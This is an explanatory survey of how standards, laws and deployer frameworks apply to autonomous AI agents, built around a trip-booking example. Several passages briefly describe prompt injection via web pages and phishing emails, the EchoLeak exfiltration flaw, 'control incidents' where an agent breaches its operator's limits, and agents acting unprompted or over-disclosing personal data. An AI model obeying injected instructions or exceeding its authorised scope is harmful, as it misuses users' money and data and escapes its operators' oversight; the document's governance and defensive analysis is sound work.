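# Governing autonomous AI agents: standards, user consent and failure reporting

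## AI agents and the kinds of rule that apply to them

An AI agent is a system built on one or more AI models that takes actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search, a calendar or a payment form. Software called the scaffold gives the model its tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Agent governance covers the laws, standards, protocols and company rules that determine what an agent may do, on whose authority it acts, and who must report it when something goes wrong.

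Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents two current definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes an "AI agent", which is a single system, from "agentic AI", which is several coordinated agents that divide a job.

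A legal duty on "agents" would cover different systems depending on whose definition the legislature copied. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 products and included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A chatbot that can add one entry to a calendar is therefore an agent under Anthropic's definition but falls outside the Index.

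US federal documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, for what others call AI, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to swap the terms. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order did not change the existing legal definitions.

### Booking a trip, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Book me a trip to next month's conference in Lisbon, for under €900." The agent has access to the user's email, calendar and payment card. The following comparison shows how a chatbot with no tools, an ordinary program and an agent would each handle this request.

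| What has to happen | Chatbot | Ordinary program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the dates | Asks the user for them | Takes them from a form the user fills in | Searches the inbox and opens the organiser's message |
| Check for clashes | Reminds the user to look | Compares dates, if a programmer wrote that check | Reads the calendar, finds a medical appointment on the first morning and looks for a later flight |
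| Choose a flight and hotel | Describes what to look for | Sorts results by price or another fixed rule | Searches several sites and weighs price against arrival time |
| Pay | Cannot | Charges the card when the user presses the button | Enters the card details and buys, unless the scaffold makes it stop and ask |
| Cope when the fare jumps at checkout | Has no knowledge of it | Shows an error, or follows a branch the programmer wrote | Goes back and tries another airline |
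| Tell the organiser | Drafts a message for the user to send | Sends a template | Writes the message and sends it |

A chatbot produces text, which can cause damage only if a person reads it and acts on it. A conventional program can act directly, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote, so an engineer can read the code beforehand to learn what it will do. An agent also acts, but its model chooses the steps as it runs. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between a task, which someone assigns and which is often finished in one exchange, and a goal, which takes many steps that nobody has listed. They concede that no single feature of agents is strictly unique to them. Still, because an agent combines tools and data sources while it runs, the conditions that cause a failure may never have existed during testing.

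*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a second way to divide the agent's work on the trip, by type of tool. Perception tools read things (the inbox, the calendar), reasoning tools analyse them (comparing fares), and action tools change something outside the agent (making the payment, messaging the organiser). An agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot spend the user's money. The distinction also applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a hotel's web page. The attack needs a perception tool to read the text and usually an action tool to do harm.

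### What people use agents for

Most agents have so far been used for software development and other IT work. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open convention for connecting agents to outside software. Of these tools, 67% were for software and IT work. Servers devoted mainly to that work (a server is the small program that bundles a set of tools) received 90% of downloads.

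Over those sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, largely because developers adopted tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The trip-booking agent would use a browser tool, which is harder to restrict than a tool that can only query one airline. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

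Downloads are only a rough proxy for use because they count installations rather than actions. Stein could match them to just 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and the calculation treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Download counts also exclude the ready-made connectors that consumers switch on inside chat apps. So the 65% mostly reflects what programmers were trying out.

Anthropic studied agents' actions directly, sampling 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies use its Claude models and having Claude classify them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, well below Stein's 90%, roughly as expected if package downloads over-represent developers. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Some 73% seemed to have a human in the loop, though this is probably too high because Claude sometimes detected a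 person where there was none. Another 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions, looked irreversible, as buying a non-refundable ticket would be.

Both datasets end in early 2026, before agents came into wide public use. Meta released its Muse agent system in September, and by mid-October *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reported that Muse had more than four million users.

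### Who sees and controls what

Suppose the traveller books through a travel company's app, and the travel company rents the model from an AI laboratory. The laboratory is a developer, an organisation that builds the model or the agent. The travel company is the deployer, which puts the agent to work, and it is also a developer if it wrote the scaffold. The traveller is the user. Everyone else the agent affects is a third party, including the airline, the hotel, the organiser and the colleagues whose messages are in the inbox. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT Agent.

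The laboratory controls how it trains the model, including how readily the model stops to ask a question. It sees each request separately, along with any email text the scaffold passes on. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into a single session, and cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders goes through. A laboratory in that position could see a request to buy a ticket to Lisbon without knowing that the same agent had bought one ten minutes earlier.

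The travel company chooses the agent's tools and sets its scope, the stated limits of its authority. For example, the agent may read the inbox but not delete anything, may spend at most €900, and loses access once the trip is booked. The company can also keep the trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and actions, but it cannot inspect the inside of the model. Staufer and colleagues describe this split in HubSpot's Breeze, a product businesses use to assemble their own agents. The platform cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will run an agent, the customer cannot inspect the underlying model, and neither can fully see what the other contributes.

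The traveller gives the agent authority by connecting the accounts, and then depends on the interface to see what the agent does and to stop it. Of the 30 products in the Index, 10 show a detailed trace of the agent's actions. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run on their own have no documented way to stop them.

Third parties have the least to go on. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is acting in 21 of the 30 products, and six products present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. The airline can refuse traffic that looks automated, or take the booking, but it has no view of the €900 limit. The colleague whose message the agent read to find the conference dates will probably never know. (The Index records public documentation up to the end of 2025, without tests of the products, so some of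 these firms may do more than they publish.)

### Levels of autonomy

How much the traveller has to do varies from product to product. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user. Applied to the Lisbon trip, their scale runs like this:

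| Level | User's role | The trip |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user searches and books; the agent summarises hotel reviews on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the agent hunts for flights while the user picks the hotel, and the user can take over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks whether an early start is worth saving €60 |
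| L4 | Approver | The agent picks everything and stops only for a login, a payment or a problem it cannot solve |
| L5 | Observer | The agent books the trip; the user can read the log and switch it off |

Autonomy in this sense is separate from what an agent can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator. That agent has high autonomy but little power. An agent that has dozens of tools but checks in before each step has a lot of power but low autonomy.

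Others have adopted the scale. Staufer and colleagues used it to classify the 30 products they studied, placing chat assistants mostly at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 or L5. Business agents were at L1 or L2 while someone was building them and often at L3 to L5 once they were running. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels, compares them to the published levels of driving automation on which car regulation is already based, and concludes that higher levels call for stricter controls.

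That seems right as a rule of thumb, but the level alone is a poor measure of risk. An L5 agent that can only look up fares poses much less risk than an L4 agent with a payment card and a user who approves whatever appears on the screen. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about their own scale: if one click of approval is all that separates an L4 agent from a dangerous result, it is nearly as risky as an L5 agent.

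Sources also disagree about where an agent's autonomy comes from. Feng and colleagues treat it as the developer's decision, while Anthropic treats it as something that emerges in use from the model's behaviour, the product's design and how each user supervises the agent. Anthropic's own coding agent asks for approval of every action by default, but users can turn this off, so the same product can run at different levels of autonomy for different users. The two views are compatible if a published level is the maximum autonomy an agent can have. A regulator would then need data from after release to know how autonomously agents actually run.

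### Kinds of rule and what gives them force

Six kinds of rule apply to the Lisbon agent or its makers, and they differ in who writes them and the consequences of ignoring them.

A legislature writes a statute, and the state can punish a breach. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires developers of the largest models to maintain safety protocols, undergo audits and report incidents, and it set up an office to enforce these requirements. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act also impose reporting duties. A regulator's guidance creates no new offence. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has published guidance on agentic AI, which *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares with other texts. But companies heed this guidance because the office enforces data protection law and the guidance indicates how the office interprets it.

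Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary. There is no fine for ignoring it, but a customer can write it into a contract, and a breach then costs money. Technical standards work in much the same way, but outside auditors can also certify compliance with some of them, and buyers can refuse to deal with a firm that lacks the certificate. One recent standard, ISO/IEC 42105, covers how to make an AI system open to human oversight while it operates. Firms have a reason to follow a protocol such as MCP because it makes their products compatible with others. Twenty of the 30 products in the Index support MCP, so all twenty can reach a hotel chain that publishes an MCP tool.

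The last kind of rule is a company policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which a company writes for itself and can rewrite. Companies follow these policies to protect their reputations, which appears to be a weaker incentive than meeting the requirements of customers' purchasing departments. Staufer and colleagues found no safety framework for 10 of the 30 products, but only five lacked any documented compliance standard. However, many of the compliance certificates concern data security and provide little information about how an agent behaves once it has a payment card.

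One kind of rule can influence another. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, aims to produce voluntary guidelines that will inform industry standards, and to encourage open protocols. A contract or a later statute can then refer to any of these.

Statutes carry the heaviest sanctions, but each has to specify what it covers, and agents fit badly into the categories legislators have chosen. The RAISE Act selects models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, and that a law should consider autonomy, tool use and the setting of deployment. The Lisbon agent, for example, could run on a modest model that anyone can download, and its payment card would not affect whether the law applied. Their criteria would be harder to apply in practice, though, because a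 developer knows before release how much computing power it used, whereas the deployer picks the tools later and the user may change the level of autonomy at any time.

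## What earlier rules for software and automated decisions assume

Most of the rules and standards that a travel company would consult before releasing the Lisbon agent predate agents. Their drafters had in mind either a program that follows the steps a programmer wrote or a system that makes decisions about people. An agent resembles both, so the old rules cover only some of what it does, and the gaps depend on what the drafters assumed.

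### Rules for software

A team that practises change control freezes a version of its program, tests it against a list of requirements, and has someone other than the programmer approve the release. Any later change gets a new version number and goes through the same steps. The team keeps the old version so that it can go back to it. Change control is part of configuration management, which means keeping a record of which version of each component is running and with what settings. NIST (2026) still lists configuration management among the key topics in the draft revision of its *Information Security Handbook*, a guide for executives.

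These tests are useful only if the agent running next month is the same one the team tested. Pustozerova and colleagues say a full description of an agent would include its permissions, the state of its memory, the versions of its tools, the data and services it can reach, its connections to other agents and the messages they exchange. Several of these change while the agent runs. The travel company can keep its own scaffold unchanged, but a hotel chain can rewrite its MCP tool without telling anyone.

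A security flaw found in software already in use usually gets a public identifier under a system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the American non-profit MITRE launched in 1999. The finder reports the flaw to the software's maker or another organization authorized to issue identifiers. That organization reserves an identifier, made up of the year and a serial number, and publishes a record that names the product, the affected versions and the type of flaw. Anyone who runs the product can then check their version against the record and install the patch.

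Agents already appear in the CVE list. Pustozerova and colleagues cite flaws in GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio, as well as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending it a crafted email. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had no version to check and nothing to install. The CVE system still worked because one maker could fix the one product involved. It is much less clear what a CVE record should contain when the weakness lies in a combination of products. For example, a mail tool and a payment tool might each work as documented, leaving neither maker a bug to fix, but together let a stranger spend the user's money by sending an email.

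NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is the US government's guide to handling computer security incidents. The 2012 edition laid out a cycle that security teams still use: prepare, detect and analyse, contain and eradicate, recover, and learn from what happened. If a thief uses an employee's password, for example, the team notices an odd login, cuts off the account, removes whatever the intruder installed, restores the system from a clean backup and writes up the case. The 2025 revision reorganised the advice around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

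Pustozerova and colleagues write that security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a flaw, with the system's operator as the victim. SP 800-61 defines an incident more broadly, including violations of an organisation's own security policies, so an agent that opened a folder it had been told not to open might count. But the procedures suit incidents caused by intruders. It is hard to say what a team should "eradicate" when the company's own agent caused the incident while working on the task the company gave it.

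US agencies have begun to fill this gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, builds on SP 800-61 but adds a new kind of event, the control incident. This is when an agent compromises its operator's limits through significant actions that neither the operator nor any attacker directed. Recovery then includes checking and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. The practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say deployers may find them applicable too. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of SP 800-61 itself as future work.

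### Rules for automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

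Courts and regulators have read the article broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan after a German credit agency calculated a score. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself the decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The article therefore applies to a company that performs an early but decisive step, even if someone else takes the last one. European data protection authorities also say that an employee who routinely approves a machine's output, with no real influence on it, does not count as human involvement. By that reading, much L4 supervision, in which a person approves whatever the agent proposes, would not count either. But someone still has to identify a step that decided something about a person, and an agent's run may consist of a hundred small steps, none of which is obviously the decision.

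Canada's rules for its federal departments start earlier, before a system goes into use. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum, and the score puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Typical effect of the decisions |
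|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, continuing |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, permanent |

If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from the risk score. A system that scores 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision, as is required at Levels III and IV. The department publishes the result and must revise it when the system's functions or scope change. This process assumes that officials can say in advance what kind of decision the system will make, and about whom.

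The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few uses and places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I), or because its intended purpose falls within eight listed areas, which include employment, education, credit and policing (Annex III). The developer of a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must:

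- run a risk management process and control the quality of the data it uses for training;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- pass a conformity assessment before sale, and monitor the system afterwards.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

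None of these high-risk duties has started. Pustozerova and colleagues give the current dates, which come from a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus: 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. (The Act's duty to report serious incidents has its own timetable.)

The classification depends on "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and documentation. Booking travel is not on the list of high-risk uses, but recruitment is. Suppose a manager opens the same agent, with the same access to the inbox, and types, "Rank the forty people who applied for the sales job." Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. On a strict reading, the manager's employer could have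 to produce technical documentation and a conformity assessment because of that one typed sentence, though few employers would probably notice.

### General management frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF, January 2023) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) describe how an organisation should manage any AI it has, and neither depends on a list of uses.

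The AI RMF is voluntary and has four functions. For the Lisbon agent, "Govern" would mean naming the person at the travel company responsible for it. "Map" would mean writing down what the agent is for, which accounts it uses and whom it could harm. Under "Measure", the company might run a thousand trial bookings and count how often the agent exceeded the budget. Under "Manage", it would decide which failures to fix, which to tolerate and when to switch the agent off. Under the framework, organisations should repeat this work throughout a system's life. Measurement depends on mapping, so if the company's map leaves out the possibility that a user will connect a work account, its trials will not include one.

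On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the Govern, Map, Measure and Manage functions. Version 1.0 remains the finished text while NIST takes comments.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics as requirements that an outside auditor can check. The organisation sets an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, chooses from 38 controls listed in an annex (explaining any it leaves out), audits itself and corrects what it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The auditor certifies how the organisation manages AI, so a company could hold a valid certificate, follow every required procedure and still have an agent that books the wrong week.

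### The Lisbon agent under each rule

| Rule | Assumption | Where the agent breaks it | Where it still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and change control | A known version that behaves in use as it did in tests | Web pages and outside tools differ from run to run, and the laboratory may update the model | The company's own code: a test can confirm that the scaffold blocks a payment of €901 |
| CVE | A flaw in a named product that its maker can patch | A hotel's page hides an instruction to book the dearest suite, and every component works as documented | The payment tool fails to check who is logged in |
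| SP 800-61 | An attacker and a victim | Unprompted, the agent emails forty attendees to ask for a spare room | A thief copies the credentials that open the traveller's inbox |
| GDPR Article 22 | One significant decision about one person | The agent makes dozens of small choices, nearly all of them for the traveller and not about anyone | The agent applies for credit to pay the hotel, and the lender's software refuses |
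| Canada's impact assessment | A type of official decision that a department can describe before launch | The traveller's agent fills in a government form, which brings no assessment because the agent is not the department's | The department's own software for deciding the application |
| AI Act, high-risk | A fixed purpose, which the provider states | The user gives a travel agent a listed task | A developer sells an agent for screening job applicants |
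| AI RMF 1.0 | A context of use that the organisation can map before it measures | The user connects a new account after the assessment | Naming who is responsible, and setting the conditions for a shutdown |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that controls the processes that matter | The laboratory, the travel company and the hotel each control a part | Checking whether the travel company investigates failures and corrects them |

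The right-hand column mostly lists things that the travel company, or another identifiable organisation, settles in advance: a spending cap, a login check, a stated purpose, a named manager. The earlier rules work about as well on these as before, and a deployer can make them cover more of what an agent does by settling more in advance. A travel agent that can call only three airline tools and cannot open a browser is much more like the software that change control was designed for. It is also less useful, because it cannot reserve a room at a guesthouse that takes bookings only through a web form.

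Article 22 fits worst, I think one has to conclude from the table, because an agent acts mostly on its user's behalf.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

Several regulators hold that the law already covers agents. The UK's four regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. When Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, the competition regulator (CMA, 2026) wrote that the same consumer protection rules apply to agents as to any other product or service. The data protection regulator's position is that autonomy does not excuse poor compliance, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI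 agents* (Stan, 2026).

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on the day of the Muse launch. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built or bought the AI. The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, still applies. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need FCA authorisation, because Parliament decides which activities require it.

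Whether an agent needs authorisation depends on what it does. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, places the line at the point where an agent stops giving information and starts to act, for instance by moving money or arranging borrowing. The Lisbon agent is close to that line. It only gives information when it compares fares, but if the travel company later lets it arrange for the traveller to pay the hotel in instalments, that could be credit broking, which Albu lists among the activities that may need authorisation. The FCA warns that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will need it later, as they change.

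The best argument for relying on existing duties is that they apply to results. New Zealand's Commerce Commission took this approach in its guidance of 18 November, which creates no new law. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that promises a refund policy the business does not offer. The business can be liable under the Fair Trading Act of 1986, and a court does not need to know how the chatbot works or whether it is an agent. A statute about agents would have to define them, and a company could then design its product to fall just outside the definition. Existing duties also apply now, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties will start more than three years after the Act came into force.

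People who want new instruments mostly accept that somebody is responsible. They argue that assigning responsibility after the event does not establish what to build, record or check beforehand, and that the older procedures that supplied those details do not fit agents. Pustozerova and colleagues find no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. They also point out that the AI Act's logging articles prescribe no specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or transfers of authority between agents. A deployer could keep every log the law requires and still be unable to show which instruction led to a payment.

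In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) argues that public services need separate treatment because mistakes can have profound consequences and correcting them is not like getting a refund. If an agent fills in a benefits claim wrongly, the claimant cannot switch to another provider. He wants the UK government to set norms for agents that use public services, so that they are not treated as a subset of the rules for shopping. He also quotes a letter that the four regulators sent to ministers on 16 November, complaining that some firms had not engaged with them early or openly. This is a problem for the view that existing law is enough, since a regulator who first sees a product at launch can apply the law only afterwards.

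American bank supervisors have taken a middle course. OCC (2026), a framework that the regulator of national banks wrote for its examiners, covers agents within ordinary bank supervision. It begins with "defined purpose and permitted use", so an examiner can ask the bank to supply the fixed purpose that the technology lacks. It then extends model risk management, which banks use to validate the statistical models behind decisions such as lending, and sorts uses into risk tiers. This seems workable for a bank, which has examiners and can forbid its staff to use an agent for any other purpose, but less so for a consumer product marketed as able to attempt whatever the user types.

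The regulators and the researchers are largely talking about different rules. Fair trading law, the Consumer Duty and financial licensing govern how a business treats its customers, and the assumptions in the table hardly affect them. Change control, CVE, incident response and the high-risk list are procedures that each need a trigger: respectively, a new version, a flaw in a product, an intrusion and a listed purpose. An agent can do damage without setting off any of them. So the regulators are probably right that a traveller with a ruined booking can hold someone to account, and the researchers are right that the travel company has no settled procedure for preventing or investigating the next ruined booking.

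The FCA's text is consistent with both views, because the duty exists but the FCA has not settled what the duty requires. The FCA asks firms to consider whether they should accept a payment that an AI agent instructs, and what liability they would take on by doing so, but it does not answer these questions. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers.

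Third parties have the most to lose while this question is unresolved, because consumer law and the Consumer Duty protect customers. If a travel company's agent reserves three rooms at a guesthouse in Lisbon and cancels two on the last evening, the guesthouse owner isn't protected as a customer. The owner has only whatever remedy the booking terms provide and perhaps a claim under general law.

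## Frameworks for organisations that deploy agents

Several governments and research groups have written procedures that the travel company could adopt for its Lisbon agent. Singapore launched one of the most detailed, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), on 22 January 2026. It is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the country's digital ministry called it the first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law points out.

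IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had sent comments. The new version adds fourteen case studies from companies and public bodies, and one from IMDA itself. It keeps the four headings of the January version: assess and bound the risks, make humans accountable, apply technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly.

### Assess and bound the risks

The deployer first asks whether the job needs an agent, since a fixed program does some jobs better. If an agent is needed, the deployer estimates how bad a mistake would be and how likely one is. The damage depends on how much error the field tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether its actions can be reversed. Mistakes become more likely with more autonomy, harder tasks and more exposure to untrusted material such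 as web pages. Version 1.5 added that they also become more likely when the deployer uses an outside supplier's agent whose workings it cannot inspect, or when the system is complex, such as one in which several agents act on each other's output.

Following the World Economic Forum, IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy. The Lisbon agent has a large action-space because it can operate a browser, even if the traveller approves every step. The Forum published its own Agent Capability and Authorization Profile in May 2026.

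Next the deployer sets limits. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data the task requires, and never more authority than the person it acts for. The agent should follow a standard procedure where one exists. Code should enforce the limits wherever possible. For example, a payment tool that rejects sums above €900 enforces that limit even if the model doesn't follow an instruction in the prompt to stay within it.

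The most concrete case study comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its own help-desk software with an agent in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on these scores, the agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

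Dayos reasons that mistakes in the first tier do no lasting damage because every action there is reversible. That does not seem to hold for access requests, which the tier includes. Someone wrongly given access can copy files before the next audit, and revoking the access does not undo the copying. Deployers therefore have to ask whether an action's consequences are reversible, as well as the action itself.

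With that correction, a travel company might sort the Lisbon agent's actions like this:

| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Can anyone undo the consequences? | Can a person check in time? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare fares | The traveller overpays a little | Yes, before purchase | Yes | Agent acts alone |
| Hold a room with free cancellation | The guesthouse turns away another guest | Only if someone cancels early | Yes | Agent acts alone, one room at a time |
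| Buy a non-refundable ticket | The traveller loses up to €900 | No | Yes, it is one purchase | Traveller approves |
| Email the organiser | The message reveals something private | No | Yes | Traveller approves |
| Change the password on the inbox | The traveller loses the account | Perhaps not | Unlikely | Agent has no tool for it |

### Make humans accountable

Under the second heading, the deployer decides who is responsible for what. IMDA suggests that senior managers set the permitted uses; product teams build, test and monitor the agent; security teams set minimum protections and attack the system to find weaknesses; and users follow the rules and report faults. PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A named owner is responsible for the system's use, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team handles changes to the model,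 and users must check each draft before using it.

Companies also have to divide responsibility among themselves. Version 1.5 distinguishes firms that provide a platform for agents from those that build agents on it, and IMDA tells deployers to agree terms on security, performance and data protection in their contracts with each. If a supplier will not provide logs or restrict its access keys, the deployer should find another solution or give the agent less to do. The travel company would want its AI laboratory to promise notice before changing the model, though a small company may have little power to secure this.

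The deployer then chooses when the agent must stop for human approval. IMDA lists high-stakes actions, irreversible ones, and unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, so the traveller might ask to be prompted about amounts above €200. Each request should be short and make the risk clear. If the approval system breaks down or nobody is available, the agent should not proceed.

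Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how a deployer can set different permission rules for different actions. It reads files without asking. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for a whole project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a command the user approved earlier now includes something suspicious.

People who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them, so version 1.5 added ways to monitor reviewers. A deployer can track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals, and how long they take. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign that reviewers are approving proposals without checking them, but they would also reject few proposals from a reliable agent. The travel company could test which explanation is right by adding a few deliberately bad proposals to its staff's queue, such as a flight on the wrong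 day, and counting how many they catch.

### Apply technical controls

Controls under the third heading apply from the agent's design through its daily use. While building the agent, the deployer sets tools to accept only strict input formats, allows connections only to approved MCP servers, and runs any code the agent writes in a sealed environment. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, keeps the limits for its payroll agent entirely outside the model. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use, the caps on expenses and the largest transfer it may make. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond those limits, and the agent never sees a salary or a bank account number. The Lisbon agent could similarly pay with a card without seeing its number.

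Before release, the deployer tests whether the agent finishes the task, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs and handles errors. The deployer should test the whole run and repeat the tests, because the same request can lead to different steps. It should also attempt forbidden actions to check whether the restrictions hold, as IMDA advises in its own case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with permissive default settings.

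Google and three Singapore agencies ran tests of this kind on an agent that operates a computer through the screen, as a person would. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that an application for social assistance did not need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use all the information it had. An agent with that habit might tell the conference organiser that the traveller is arriving late because of a medical appointment. A test that checked only the final booking would miss this disclosure, because the booking itself would be correct.

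IMDA advises organisations to release an agent gradually after testing it, and to monitor it. In October 2025, GovTech, the government's technology agency, gave its own staff two coding agents, which they could use only for less critical systems and without access to MCP servers. By May 2026 it was starting to connect the agents to approved MCP servers and to extend them to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

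Version 1.5 also added change management. A new model, a modified tool or a drop in performance should trigger a review, with more scrutiny for bigger changes. This partly solves the problem of the hotel chain that rewrites its MCP tool without telling anyone. But a deployer can review only the changes it detects. The travel company would have to compare the tool's published description with the version it approved, and could still miss a change in the tool's code.

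### Enable end-user responsibility

IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from employees who use one in their own work. Customers need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which human to contact when it fails. Employees need training as well, including on how agents typically fail. Workday, a business software company, gives users of its recruiting agent a factsheet that includes what the agent cannot do, such as make hiring decisions.

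Version 1.5 covers lost skills in more detail. If agents take over the routine work that new staff learn from, a company may have nobody who can do the job by hand when the agent fails. The travel company would notice this during an airline strike, when thousands of travellers need new flights and its agent cannot log in to the airline's site.

The traveller would do reasonably well under these four headings, and the guesthouse owner in Lisbon less well. IMDA includes disruption to outside systems among the risks a deployer should assess, but the duties to inform people and give them a contact are owed only to users.

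### What other frameworks add

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) on 1 May. It focuses on attackers, who could, for example, send a phishing email containing a prompt injection that makes an inbox-monitoring agent download malware.

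The agencies are also more sceptical than IMDA about whether to use an agent at all. For repetitive work, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests that organisations consider whether they could reduce or drop the process. Those that go ahead should start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. The agencies call human oversight and rigorous monitoring "essential prerequisites", in a passage reproduced in ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance*.

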